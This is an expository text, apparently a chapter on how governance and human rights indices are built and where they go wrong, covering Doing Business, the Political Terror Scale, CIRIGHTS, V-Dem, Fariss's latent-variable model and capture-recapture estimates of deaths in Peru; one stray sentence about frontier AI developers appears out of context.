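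Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett concluded that strict rules combined with weak enforcement create room for "deals". A well-connected firm may get its permit in days while a competitor without connections waits months. Cutting the official number of days would then improve a country's *Doing Business* figure without necessarily helping the competitor.

The comparison has limits. *Doing Business* described a standard firm, usually in the country's largest business city, while the surveys covered many kinds of firm in more places. The surveys also missed entrepreneurs who gave up on opening a business because of the rules. These differences could explain some of the gap in average times, but they do not easily explain why firms facing the same rules had such different experiences.

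### How *Doing Business* ended

The World Bank suspended *Doing Business* in 2020 after reports of irregularities in its data, and ended it in September 2021. The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank had hired to investigate, reported that staff had changed China's data in the 2018 edition under pressure from the Bank's leaders. China would otherwise have fallen to 85th place, but the published ranking put it 78th, the same as the year before. At the time, the Bank was seeking its member governments' support for a capital increase. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, disputed the findings about her role. The Bank's own review also found irregularities in the 2020 edition's data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan.

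The World Bank assigned China's score in *Doing Business*, but the Bank belongs to its member governments, which supply its capital and include the countries it ranked. Governments can therefore influence an index that ranks them even when a third party produces it. To judge an index's independence, readers need to know who assigns the scores, who funds the assessor, and who can overrule the scoring staff.

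In 2024 the Bank published the first edition of a successor, *Business Ready*, which gives separate scores for a country's regulations, for the public services that help firms comply with them, and for how efficiently the system works in practice. The scores for practice draw partly on surveys of firms. A country with well-written laws and slow public offices can score high on regulations and low on practice, so a government can't use a legal reform to hide poor practice. Separating the scores does not by itself prevent tampering. The Bank has also committed to publishing detailed data so that outsiders can reproduce its results, but it still answers to the governments it assesses.

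### The case for measuring rules

Rules are still worth measuring despite these gaps, partly because the text determines what a lawyer can argue and a court can enforce. Under Egypt's narrow definition of torture, for example, a prosecutor may be unable to charge an officer with torture for beating someone as a punishment rather than to get a confession, however good the evidence. A measure of how often police beat suspects would not reveal this obstacle.

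A parliament can also amend a legal definition of torture in a single session, but retraining the police and persuading victims that it is safe to complain may take years. Reformers can therefore ask for a specific amendment and check whether it passed. Responsibility for a law is clearer too, because the legislature chooses the wording, while officials' conduct depends partly on war, poverty and how well ministers control them.

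Measuring compliance also requires rules. Without the constitutional texts, Law and Versteeg could have measured how governments treated people but not whether they kept their promises. Weak rules can still help people who want better conduct. Russia's religious groups, for example, used the constitution to delay restrictions.

The choice of measure depends on the question.

| Question | Evidence needed |
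|---|---|
| Can a prosecutor charge an officer with torture? | The text of the law |
| What could parliament fix this year? | The text of the law |
| How common is torture? | A measure of practice |
| Does the government keep its promises? | The text, matched with a measure of practice |
| Did adopting the rule improve conduct? | Both, over time, with a comparison to similar countries that did not adopt it |

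## How observed practice becomes a human rights score

Researchers who measure government practice seldom witness it. They usually read accounts that other people have compiled and use fixed written criteria to give the country a number on an ordered scale. This number is called a *standards-based score*. Coders scored evidence of torture in Brazil in 2019 this way.

### From a prison complaint to a number

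In January and February 2019, the ombudsman's office of the prison administration in São Paulo state received 73 reports of torture, 66 of them connected with one detention centre in Osasco. They described long punishment in isolation cells, psychological torture and a lack of health care. The newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* published the figures in March, and the US State Department later included them in its annual human rights report on Brazil. *The Political Terror Scale (PTS) Codebook* (Haschke, 2025) uses the passage from the State Department report to teach coders what to count.

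Much abuse never reaches an annual report. A prisoner has to complain, someone has to record the complaint, and a journalist, lawyer or local group usually has to make it public before the report's writer can use it. In this case, an office inside the prison administration made the first record, and a newspaper brought it to a wider audience.

Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the State Department compile such material into annual reports that cover much of the world. Embassy officers write the first drafts of the State Department's reports and staff in Washington edit them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025). The reports draw on local groups, foreign officials and international organisations, among other sources. Opinio Juris' *The Trump Administration’s Subversion of the State Department’s Human Rights Reporting* (2025), co-written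 by a former head of the department's Office of Global Criminal Justice, describes earlier editions as heavy with statistics, individual cases and citations to rights groups and the press.

The Political Terror Scale (PTS), a project at the University of North Carolina, Asheville, gives each country's report a score from 1 to 5. It measures violence and unlawful detention by agents of the state, including killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. The motive doesn't matter, so a beating to extract a bribe counts as much as one to silence a critic.

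| PTS level | Conditions in the country |
|---|---|
| 1 | The rule of law is secure and nobody is in prison for their views. Torture is rare or exceptional, and political murder extremely rare. |
| 2 | Some people are in prison for non-violent political activity, but few. Torture and beatings are exceptional, and political murder is rare. |
| 3 | Political imprisonment is extensive, or was until recently. Political murder and brutality may be common. |
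| 4 | Violations affect large numbers of people. Murder, disappearance and torture are a common part of life, but mainly threaten those active in politics or ideas. |
| 5 | The terror of level 4 extends to the whole population, and leaders set no limits on how they pursue their goals. |

Coders first check whether the alleged abuse happened in the country during the year being scored, violated someone's physical integrity, and was committed by a state agent or someone acting with the state's consent. The Osasco complaints meet all these conditions. So does an incident in Fortaleza, where police stopped a couple in their car and beat them, and an officer whipped the woman. Police searches of poor people's homes without warrants do not count, because they violate privacy rather than physical integrity.

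These rules leave out some serious harm. Saudi Arabia had executed 177 people by 11 November 2019, but PTS coders ignore the death penalty when a court imposes it. They also ignore the killing of a Chechen exile in Berlin that German prosecutors attributed to Russian intelligence, because it took place outside Russia. Almost half the prisoners in Madagascar were malnourished in 2018, according to the Red Cross, but coders would need evidence that officials withheld food on purpose to count this. Two projects with different rules can therefore score the same country differently even if neither makes a mistake.

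Coders then weigh how severe the abuses are, how often they occur and how much of the population they threaten. Few reports give exact numbers, so coders rely heavily on words such as "isolated", "routinely" and "widespread". The Political Terror Scale's *Documentation* requires them to set aside anything they know from elsewhere and score each country "as if the reports are accurate and complete". A coder who is unsure between 3 and 4 must choose 3.

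At least two coders score each report separately, and their scores match about 80% of the time. When the scores differ, the coders discuss why, and a third coder decides if they still can't agree. The project then publishes up to three scores for each country and year, one for each organisation's report, so readers can see when the sources disagree.

### Twenty-five rights in one index

CIRIGHTS covers many more rights. It grew out of CIRI, a dataset named after its founders, David Cingranelli and David Richards, and its scores begin in 1981. Mark, Filippov and Cingranelli (2024) explain in *CIRIGHTS* that scorers give most rights a 0 for widespread violations, a 1 for some violations or a 2 for full protection. Two people score each right in each country, and one of the project's leaders settles any dispute they can't resolve. The scorers use the State Department's reports for nearly all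 rights, and for some they add Amnesty's or a specialised report on a subject such as religious freedom.

Mark and colleagues would record the number of violations if they had accurate counts, but annual reports almost never include them. Scorers can be more confident that torture is widespread than that it happened 4,000 times. However, a government could halve the amount of torture and still score 0 if what remained was widespread.

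CIRIGHTS scores law and practice separately for ten of the 25 rights in its main list. These ten include fair trials, women's social rights and all the workers' rights. To score fair trials, researchers check 14 criteria, such as the rights to appeal, call witnesses and have an interpreter. The older CIRI dataset gave women's social rights a single score that combined law and practice.

The project also adds the rights together in an index from 0 to 100. A country gets four points for each right it does not violate, two for each right with minor violations and none for each right with widespread violations. With ten rights in the first group, ten in the second and five in the third, the total is

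(10 × 4) + (10 × 2) + (5 × 0) = 60.

Nearly two-thirds of countries score below 65. Canada and Sweden lead with 96, and Iran comes last with 2.

Countries with the same total can have very different records. A government that fully respected 15 rights and widely violated the other ten would also score 60, and those ten might include the rights not to be tortured or killed for political reasons. The index gives torture the same weight as the minimum wage and treats a change from widespread to minor violations as equal to a change from minor violations to none. Anyone who disagrees can apply other weights to the separate scores.

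A 2 means only that scorers found no evidence of violations in the reports they used, as Rundlett, Izadi and colleagues (2024) point out in the *Global Rights Project 2024 Report*. They convert CIRIGHTS scores into letter grades and give Monaco and San Marino an A. They also find that human rights records tend to be worse in countries with larger populations. Small states may well treat people better, but size could also affect the scores because CIRIGHTS applies the same standard to every country, and a large country has more officials who might break a rule and probably more monitors looking for violations.

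Most annual reports appear in the spring after the year they describe, and the CIRIGHTS team needs about another year to score them and clean the data. The 2024 grades therefore describe conditions in 2022. Errors can still get through. One table in the 2024 report lists Iran at 0 and Afghanistan at 2.1, and another reverses the two scores.

### Asking people instead of reading reports

Document coding misses what monitors know but have not published. The Human Rights Measurement Initiative (HRMI) tries to collect this knowledge by surveying human rights researchers, lawyers and others who follow abuses in a country. It then uses a statistical model to make their answers comparable between countries. An HRMI co-founder writes in *U.S. standing on human rights is falling fast* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that HRMI's data include information missing from public reports.

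A survey can also be faster and cover places that a documentary source leaves out. By August 2026 HRMI had scores for 2025, when the United States got significantly worse on eight of the nine civil and political rights that HRMI measures. The State Department publishes no human rights report on the United States, so the PTS has never had a State Department score for it.

HRMI's survey method limits its coverage and makes its scores hard to reproduce. Mark and colleagues note that it scores only a small set of countries. Anyone who doubts a PTS score for Brazil can reread the 2019 report and apply the rules again, but nobody can repeat a 2019 survey with the same people and the same memories. Many respondents also work for organisations that campaign against the governments they assess. In the most repressive countries, few qualified people may be able to answer safely, and protecting their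 identities makes their answers harder for outsiders to check.

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, surveys country experts, many of them academics. Several experts normally answer each question about a country. They rate torture on a five-point scale, from 0 (systematic and approved by leaders) to 4 (none). V-Dem combines such answers into a human rights index. According to Rundlett and colleagues, the index covers eight rights, compared with 24 in their own grades.

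Experts may rate the same conduct differently because some are stricter than others. Suppose V-Dem gives two experts the same description of an invented country. The strict one calls torture there frequent and answers 1, while the lenient one calls it occasional and answers 2. The strict expert then gives Country A a 1, and the lenient expert gives Country B a 2. Country B looks better on the raw answers, but the two countries look about the same after adjusting for the experts' strictness.

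V-Dem's statistical model makes this adjustment for all its experts at once. It uses the invented cases, and the experts who rate more than one country, to estimate how strict each expert is. It gives less weight to experts whose answers often don't fit the pattern of their colleagues' answers. The model produces a range of plausible scores as well as a best estimate.

The model needs this overlap because, if all the experts on one country were lenient and rated nothing else, their answers would look just like those of strict experts describing a better government. Giving less weight to unusual answers can also make scores less accurate when one expert knows about abuses that the others have missed. V-Dem can cover long periods and questions that annual reports address unevenly, but readers can't trace an expert's answer to a particular passage the way they can trace part of Brazil's PTS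 score to the Osasco complaints.

*Event data* record single violations, ideally with a date, a place and a victim. The Sub-National Analysis of Repression Project, for example, collects individual allegations from annual human rights reports. Such data can show which regions of a country have the most reported abuse, whereas CIRIGHTS scores don't distinguish between regions, between ethnic groups or between men and women. But event data depend heavily on what people manage to record. A coder who reads that police "routinely beat" suspects has good reason to assign a bad score, but no single case to add to a count.

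### What agreement between coders can prove

*Inter-coder agreement* is how often two people who score the same evidence separately reach the same score. The 80% figure for the PTS sounds high, but coders will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this problem, compares the agreement observed with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

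A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders read 100 reports and decide whether each describes widespread torture. The table gives two possible sets of results.

| | Torture often widespread | Torture rarely widespread |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders answer yes | 40 | 0 |
| Both answer no | 40 | 80 |
| Only the first answers yes | 10 | 10 |
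| Only the second answers yes | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

In the first set, each coder answers yes half the time. By chance, they would both answer yes in 25% of cases (0.5 × 0.5) and both answer no in another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.60. In the second set, each coder answers yes for only ten reports, so chance agreement is (0.1 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.9), or 82%. The coders agree on 80 reports because both usually answer no, but they never identify the same report as a case of widespread torture.

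The PTS has five levels, which makes chance agreement less likely. In the Political Terror Scale release for 2024, 33% of State Department reports were scored at level 1, 23% at level 2, 25% at level 3, 12% at level 4 and 7% at level 5. If both coders had used the levels in those proportions, they would have agreed by chance about 24% of the time, and 80% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.74. This is a rough estimate, since the 80% figure does not refer to that year's State Department reports alone. Researchers can also use a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between levels 2 and 3 as smaller than one between levels 1 and 5.

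A kappa of 0.74 would be good evidence that coders apply the rules consistently, but weak evidence that their scores are right, because both coders read the same report. If nobody had published the Osasco complaints, two careful coders could have agreed perfectly on a score that didn't reflect them. Some PTS rules may even increase agreement while reducing accuracy. Coders must ignore a massacre they know about if the report omits it, which helps their scores agree but makes them too low.

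A study by Daniel Arnon, Peter Haschke and Baekkwan Park, cited by Mark and colleagues, compared human scores with machine-learning scores and found that bias came from the source reports, not from the people scoring them. Park has since worked with the CIRIGHTS team on a method for training an AI model to score reports as its research assistants do, according to the University of Rhode Island's *Global RIghts Project 2025 Annual Report* (2025). A model that closely matched the assistants could make scoring much faster, but it would make the same errors wherever the reports were incomplete. To test the scores' accuracy, researchers need evidence from outside the reports, such as a survey of former prisoners or police archives opened by a later government.

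### When a major source changes

Congress began requiring the State Department's human rights reports in the 1970s, when it wanted to restrict aid to governments that grossly violated rights. Critics found the first editions thin and lacking in objectivity. According to the Congressional Research Service, the reports improved, and many observers came to regard them as authoritative.

The reports were never free of politics. In their summary of earlier research, Mark and colleagues warn that the reports may favour US allies and may be harsher on authoritarian governments and leaders on the far left. One study they cite found that presidents' party politics had little effect on the reports until Donald Trump's first administration, when coverage of gender, abortion and the rights of sexual minorities changed markedly. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch have their own incentives, since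 exaggerating abuses might bring in members and donations. Monitors' standards can also change over time, even when no government interferes.

A much larger change came on 12 August 2025, when the State Department published its reports on 2024. They had no dedicated sections on fair trials, privacy, freedom of movement, political participation, or freedom of assembly and association outside work. Freedom House, a US research and advocacy group, also lists prison conditions among the omissions. One might expect to find evidence like the Osasco complaints in a section on that subject. The department said it had streamlined the reports to make them more useful and to follow the law's requirements more closely.

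Cuts also affected the subjects that remained. LAist reported that editors had been told in a memo to keep just one "illustrative incident" for each type of violation, however widespread the abuse. The report on Israel shrank from 103 pages to nine, according to the second part of the Opinio Juris article. Human Rights Watch's *US rights report mixes facts deception political spin* (2025) accused the administration of manipulating its account of abuses in certain countries and leaving out whole subjects.

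The missing sections could badly distort CIRIGHTS scores. Five of the 25 rights in its index match subjects that the department dropped: fair trials, elections, assembly and association, movement within a country, and travel abroad. A country whose government widely violated all five before and after the change would gain 20 points (5 × 4) if scorers had no other source and treated the missing sections as an absence of violations.

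Scorers can avoid this by recording a missing section as missing data, which leaves gaps in the index, or by using other reports, which cover fewer places. For 2024 the PTS scored 198 State Department reports but only 153 from Amnesty and 104 from Human Rights Watch. At least 45 countries or territories with a State Department score therefore had no Amnesty score to replace it. The CIRIGHTS grades published in 2024 cover 2022, so they predate the problem.

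The missing sections are less likely to affect PTS scores because the PTS measures only physical abuse and detention, and the law still requires the department to cover violations such as torture. The limit of one incident is more likely to distort the scores, since coders have to judge how often abuse occurs. A single example of torture might look like an isolated case unless the report still described torture as "systematic", in which case it could get the same score as before.

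The PTS team scored the shortened reports as usual, and its announcement of the results mentioned no adjustment for their length. About 33% of the State Department reports received level 1, compared with 21% of Amnesty's and 7% of Human Rights Watch's. Much of that gap could be because the three organisations cover different countries. A better test would check whether State Department scores for the countries all three cover improved in 2024 relative to the other two organisations' scores. Inside Climate News (2025) has published data and code for comparing the text of the department's reports from 2016 to 2024, which could help researchers tell an improved record from a shorter report.

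In November 2025 the department reportedly told its embassies to cover new subjects in the next edition, including diversity policies, abortion and gender-transition surgery for children. The Congressional Research Service could not tell whether the department also meant to restore any of the sections it had dropped. If a source keeps changing what it covers, researchers can't easily compare scores from different years, even if their scoring rules stay the same.

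CIRIGHTS also uses the department's separate reports on religious freedom and human trafficking. JNS's *US religious freedom panel criticizes State Dept, urges action on Syria, Qatar* reports that in March 2026 the US Commission on International Religious Freedom, a panel that Congress created, complained that the department had repeatedly missed legal deadlines for sending Congress its religious freedom findings. A spokesperson replied that the department was committed to submitting them. The department released its 2026 trafficking report in October, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Release of the 2026 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2026).

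Embassies, Amnesty and HRMI's respondents can all draw on the same local investigators, so switching to other annual reports would not solve a problem that starts with the people who collect the evidence. The United States had been the largest funder of human rights work for decades before it cut nearly all its foreign aid in early 2025. Human Rights Watch's *US Foreign Aid Cuts Harm Human Rights Globally* (2026) describes the effects in 16 countries, including Turkmenistan, and reports that the cuts halted investigations and made abuses harder to document. Human Rights Watch has an interest in the matter because it belongs to the movement that lost the money. But if local investigators stop work, all these sources may record fewer violations, and a country's score could improve because nobody was recording complaints.

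## Correcting for violations that monitors miss or judge by changing standards

A simple identity shows how the loss of local investigators can improve a country's record:

recorded violations = true violations × detection probability.

The *detection probability* is the chance that an observer notices a violation that occurred. Researchers see only recorded violations. If they treat these as a measure of conduct, they assume that detection is equally likely everywhere.

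Suppose two countries have the same population, but police in one of them keep journalists out and beat ten times as many people.

| | Open country | Closed country |
|---|---|---|
| True beatings in a year | 200 | 2,000 |
| Detection probability | 60% | 3% |
| Recorded beatings | 120 | 60 |

The closed country has ten times as many beatings as the open one, but each is one-twentieth as likely to be recorded. The open country therefore has twice as many recorded beatings and would do worse in any ranking based on them.

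A researcher who knew both detection probabilities could correct the figures by division: 120 ÷ 0.60 gives 200 beatings in the open country, and 60 ÷ 0.03 gives 2,000 in the closed one. Usually nobody knows these probabilities, and a wrong guess distorts the estimate most where detection is lowest. Guessing 2% instead of 3% for the closed country would raise its estimate from 2,000 to 3,000. An error of one percentage point for the open country would change its estimate by only three or four beatings.

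The identity also leaves out false allegations and cases that two sources report under different names, both of which inflate the record. Standards-based scores depend less directly on counts, but a report's writer is unlikely to call torture widespread after hearing about only a few cases.

### Torture allegations in Sweden

Sweden shares first place in the CIRIGHTS index, yet Amnesty International and the US State Department have described recurring allegations of torture and ill-treatment by its security forces. In *Ill Treatment and Torture in Sweden*, Eck and Fariss (2018) attribute this unexpected record to differences in institutional transparency between countries, which earlier projects to measure human rights had not discussed.

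Swedish law gives the public a right to see most official documents, so a journalist or an Amnesty researcher may be able to find records of a complaint against a police officer. If a prisoner in Turkmenistan makes the same complaint, there may be no record of it outside the prison. The Swedish allegations may well be true, but counting them is a poor way to compare Sweden with a country that hides more. It would be safer to compare Sweden with a country that has similar courts, newspapers and rules on access to records.

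### The information paradox

Monitors' ability to detect violations can also change within a country, and it has become much better since the 1970s. *Information Effects and Human Rights Data* (Clark and Sikkink, 2010) describes a *human rights information paradox*: as monitors publish more information about a wider range of violations, they may make conditions seem to be getting worse.

The growth they describe was large. In the early 1970s one person at the State Department was responsible for human rights, and by the end of the Clinton administration the department's human rights bureau had more than 100 staff. Amnesty's staff grew from 40 in 1976 to 150 in 1981. In Latin America, the number of domestic human rights organisations rose from 220 to 550 between 1981 and 1990. The State Department's reports on Latin American countries grew by an average of 344 words a year from 1981 to 2006,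 while Amnesty's stayed about the same length.

Longer reports could have worse scores because worse abuses take longer to describe. To separate the effect of length from that of the abuses, Clark and Sikkink compared each country with itself over time, holding constant its score in the previous year and the score that coders gave it from the other organisation's report. Longer reports still had slightly worse PTS scores. Scores in CIRI, the predecessor of CIRIGHTS, got slightly worse as Amnesty's reports got longer, but showed no clear relationship with the length of the State Department's reports.

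This evidence is suggestive but not decisive. If Amnesty learned of a massacre that the State Department missed, its report would be longer and the score based on it would rightly be worse, but the test would attribute the worse score to the report's length. Clark and Sikkink call their control for the true level of abuse imperfect.

They found a second problem in the scores for Brazil. Coders rated later years of widespread police abuse about as badly as earlier years of large-scale killings and disappearances, so similar scores could reflect very different state conduct. This may be partly because CIRI's early guidelines gave the worst score to any type of abuse with 50 or more violations in a year. A government that cut political killings from 3,000 a year to 60 would have shown no improvement in its score.

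Clark and Sikkink also compared the scores with the deaths and disappearances that Latin American truth commissions later documented. They found that scores tended to stick at the worst levels, so the scales may detect a decline in human rights more readily than a recovery. In the published version of their study, they advise extra caution in drawing conclusions about change from such summary data.

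David Richards, one of CIRI's founders, disagreed in *The Myth of Information Effects in Human Rights Data*. According to *Machine Learning Human Rights and Wrongs*, a later study of the same debate, he found little evidence that more information had distorted the scores. He argued that the overall scales were stable, with few exceptions, and that report length was not what mattered. In *Response to David L. Richards*, Clark and Sikkink (2016) addressed his arguments about word counts, the Latin American cases and the global averages.

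If the average stays flat for 30 years, governments may have behaved the same way throughout and monitors may have judged them the same way. Or governments may have improved while monitors became stricter at about the same rate. To tell which happened, researchers need evidence that wouldn't be affected by a change in the monitors' standards.

### How Fariss modelled a changing standard

Examiners face a similar problem when they want to know whether students are improving. If the marking gets harsher every year, average marks may stay level while students learn more. One solution is to reuse some questions and mark them the same way each year. If students do better on those questions, they have probably improved, even if their average marks haven't risen.

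In *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, Fariss (2014) applied this idea to governments, using statistical models first developed for educational tests. He argued that monitors had become stricter because they looked harder for abuse, looked in more places and classified more acts as abuse. Amnesty, for example, concentrated on political prisoners in its early years and did not document disappearances in Guatemala until 1976, although state agents there had frequently made opponents disappear in the 1960s and early 1970s. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights said that it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously called only "inhuman and degrading treatment".

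The model treats each country's respect for human rights in each year as a *latent variable*, a quantity that nobody can observe directly and that researchers estimate from several imperfect indicators. Fariss limited it to freedom from killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment. He used 13 indicators of two kinds:

- Eight were standards-based scores: four from CIRI, two from the PTS, Hathaway's torture ratings, and a dataset that codes Amnesty's allegations of torture.
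- Five were event data, which record whether a country had a genocide, a mass killing, political executions or similar events in a given year.

Each indicator has *cut points*, the thresholds that separate one score from the next. A country whose respect for rights lies below the lowest cut point will probably get the worst score, and one above the highest will probably get the best. The word "probably" matters because coders and reports make mistakes. In words, the probability that a country gets a particular score is the probability of falling below that score's upper cut point minus the probability of falling below its lower one. In symbols, it is

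P(y = k) = F(αₖ − βθ) − F(αₖ₋₁ − βθ).

Here θ is the country's latent level of respect, y is its score on one indicator, and k is a possible value of that score. The αs are the cut points, and β measures how closely the indicator follows θ. F is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

Fariss estimated two versions of the model. In the first, the cut points for every indicator stayed the same from year to year. In the second, the cut points for the standards-based scores could change each year, while those for the event data stayed fixed. Both versions assume that a country's level of respect in one year is likely to be close to its level the year before.

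A changing cut point can hide progress. Suppose β is 1, a country's level of respect is 1, and the cut point for the worst torture score is −1. The country's chance of that score is F(−1 − 1) = F(−2), or about 12%. Monitors then become stricter, and the cut point rises to 0. If the country's conduct stays the same, its chance of the worst score rises to F(−1), or about 27%. If its level of respect also rises from 1 to 2, the chance is again F(−2), or about 12%, so its score probably won't show the improvement.

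The standards-based scores alone can't show which of these changes took place, because the probability of a given score depends only on the gap between the cut point and the country's conduct. The event data therefore have to serve as the reused exam questions. Fariss considered them suitable because the researchers who compile them revise old entries when new evidence emerges, whereas the State Department doesn't revise its report for 1980, and because mass killings are easier to identify than torture in a police cell.

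### What the model found

The estimates cover 9,267 country-years (one country in one year) from 1949 to 2010. Average respect for these rights declined until the 1970s and then improved. When Fariss kept all the cut points fixed, most of the improvement disappeared. The standards-based scores begin in 1976, so the estimates for earlier years use only event data.

The cut points for most of the standards-based scores moved in the direction Fariss expected. CIRI's measure of political imprisonment was one exception, which fits Amnesty's long-standing focus on the subject. The dataset on torture allegations was the other, perhaps because it covers only 1995 to 2005.

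The model with shifting standards also fitted the data better. Fariss compared the two versions using a statistic that rewards good fit and penalises complexity, so that lower scores are better. The new model scored 53,706 and the old one 55,027, a difference of 1,321. A difference of more than 5 or 10 usually counts as substantial. The new model's advantage was greatest in predicting the event data.

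This is strong evidence that the two kinds of indicator diverged, but weaker evidence about which one drifted, because the model allows only the standards-based scores to drift. Fariss based his case for that choice on the history of monitoring. He argued that the flat trend could be right only if monitors had kept their standards constant while the compilers of event data adopted an increasingly loose definition of repression.

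He then repeated a standard test of the Convention against Torture. With the old scores, countries that had ratified it seemed to respect these rights less than otherwise similar countries that had not, but with the new scores they seemed to respect them more. The difference between the two results was statistically clear (p < 0.004), but the evidence that the new positive relationship differed from zero was weaker (p just under 0.098). If there were no relationship, one at least this strong would appear by chance almost one time in ten, whereas the usual threshold is one in 20.

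The reversal is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that ratification goes with worse conduct than for the claim that it goes with better conduct. Fariss warned that his test was not designed to show cause and effect. Governments that already respected rights may have been more likely to ratify. In a later article on human rights treaties, he reported that the positive relationship held when measured and modelled in several other ways.

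### The random-number test

Four years later, CIRI's other founder, Cingranelli, worked with Filippov to test where the improvement came from. In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018), they repeated Fariss's analysis but replaced the real values of every indicator of lesser violations, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers. The improving trend was identical. Their *Online Appendix for Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* reports that several ways of generating the random numbers gave similar results, and that five indicators of mass killing alone produced a similar trend.

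When they changed the model so that all the indicators could have a similar effect on the estimates, the improvement vanished. They concluded that Fariss's assumptions gave heavy weight to rare mass killings and discounted more common abuses.

Fariss replied in 2019 with *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*. In its *Supplementary Appendix*, he denied giving mass killings extra weight. An indicator's weight in this kind of model is β, and both his original models treated the event data in the same way. They differed in whether the cut points for the standards-based scores could move. He also argued that his estimates reflect variation in every indicator, including torture, and that CIRI's torture scores are the only standards-based scores that decline before any correction. CIRI's scores for disappearances and political imprisonment improved, while its scores for extrajudicial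 killing stayed flat.

He also expanded the model to 16 indicators and fixed the cut points of the two standards-based scores that had shown no drift in 2014, which gave the model some anchors besides the killing data. These anchors are not fully independent of the killing data, however, because the evidence that the two scores had not drifted came from a model anchored in that data.

Fariss is right that β is not what separates his two models. But if the cut points for torture can move freely every year, a worldwide fall in reported torture could mean either better conduct or more lenient monitors, and the torture scores alone cannot show which. The model's worldwide trend therefore depends on the data on mass killing, which is why random numbers could replace the torture scores without disturbing it. The real scores can still help to distinguish one country from another within a year.

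The disagreement is therefore about whether a fall in mass killing is good evidence that governments also torture and imprison fewer people. Fariss assumes that one underlying level of respect drives all these abuses. That is plausible for a government that both tortures and kills its opponents, but another government might switch from killing them to torture and prison because these attract less attention. The alternative, letting the torture scores influence the trend directly, works only if the standards behind those scores stayed fairly constant, and the history of Amnesty's work and the European Court's own statement suggest that they did not.

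The evidence supports some correction for stricter monitoring, but doesn't establish how large it should be. The claim that mass killing has declined since the 1970s is better supported than the claim that torture has. Clark and Sikkink suggested a more direct test: rescoring past years for a sample of countries using what people know now. If coders applied one standard to evidence from truth commissions and police archives, the difference between the old and new scores would show how much the original reports had missed.

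Fariss's model also corrects only for changes in standards over time. In any one year, it applies the same cut points to every country, so it can't adjust for Sweden being more open than Turkmenistan. It could in principle treat the State Department's shortened reports on 2024 as a change of standard, using Amnesty's and Human Rights Watch's scores for comparison. But if the department had cut its criticism of some governments more than others, a single adjustment for the year would still leave those governments with scores that were too favourable. A model like this also needs many cases, and there are very few frontier AI developers.

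### Estimating the victims on no list

Deaths allow a more direct correction, because researchers can compare two organisations' lists of victims' names. Biologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a church group lists 200 people killed in a conflict and a newspaper lists 150. Sixty names appear on both lists. The church group has therefore recorded 60 of the newspaper's 150 victims, or 40%. If it recorded 40% of all victims, its 200 names imply a total of 200 ÷ 0.40, or 500. The general formula is

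estimated total = (names on list A × names on list B) ÷ names on both.

The two lists together contain 200 + 150 − 60, or 290 different people. The remaining 210 victims appear on neither.

| | On the newspaper's list | Not on the newspaper's list |
|---|---|---|
| On the church's list | 60 | 140 |
| Not on the church's list | 90 | 210 (estimated) |

In effect, the method uses each list to estimate the probability that the other includes a given victim. It assumes that appearing on one list makes a victim neither more nor less likely to appear on the other, which is often false. Both organisations may rely on the same local lawyer, so a victim the lawyer knows about gets onto both lists. Or the organisations may divide the country between them, so their lists have few names in common.

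Suppose the true total is 500 in every case, and only the overlap changes.

| Names on both lists | Likely reason | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | The organisations share sources | 300 | 500 |
| 60 | The lists are independent | 500 | 500 |
| 30 | The organisations cover different areas | 1,000 | 500 |

Two lists alone can't show which row is correct. Lists that share sources make the estimate too low. This is a problem because the victims missing from every list tend to be those every organisation finds hard to reach.

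The lists can be dependent even if the organisations never share information. Suppose there are 250 deaths in cities, of which each organisation records 60%, and 250 in remote villages, of which each records 20%. Each list then has 150 city names and 50 village names. If the organisations work independently, 90 city names and 10 village names will appear on both lists. A single estimate for the whole country is (200 × 200) ÷ 100, or 400, which is 100 too few. Separate estimates for cities and villages are (150 × 150) ÷ 90 and (50 × 50) ÷ 10, or 250 each, which add up to the correct total of 500. Statisticians therefore often group deaths by place and period before estimating the total.

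A third list helps too, because analysts can check whether two of the lists overlap more than expected among the people on the third. They still have to make an assumption about the victims who aren't on any list. If soldiers killed everyone in a village and left nobody to report it, those victims may have had no chance of being listed, in which case the method can't count them.

Matching the names is another source of error. If clerks in the first example failed to match ten of the 60 shared names because the spellings differed, the estimate would rise from 500 to 600.

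### The dispute over Peru

Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission used the method in 2003 to estimate how many people had died in the country's internal conflict between 1980 and 2000. The commission had reports of about 24,000 people who had died or disappeared. Its statisticians matched names across the commission's own testimonies and records from the national ombudsman's office and human rights organisations, and made separate estimates for different parts of the country. They estimated a total of 69,280 deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 61,007 to 77,552. They attributed 46% of the deaths to the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgent group, and 30% to the state, the two main parties to the conflict.

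The Shining Path's share was the hardest to estimate. Human rights organisations had mainly documented abuses by the state, so their lists contained few of the insurgents' victims and overlapped too little with the commission's for a direct estimate. The statisticians therefore calculated the share by subtraction from broader totals.

In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendon challenged the result in the journal *Research & Politics*. He estimated the Shining Path's killings directly and arrived at a total death toll of about 48,000, with the state responsible for more deaths than the insurgents. Daniel Manrique-Vallier and Patrick Ball, who had worked on the original estimate, published a refutation of his analysis in the same journal. With David Sulmont, they also used seven lists to make a new estimate of about 58,000 deaths, which is well above Rendon's figure but below the low end of the commission's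 original range.

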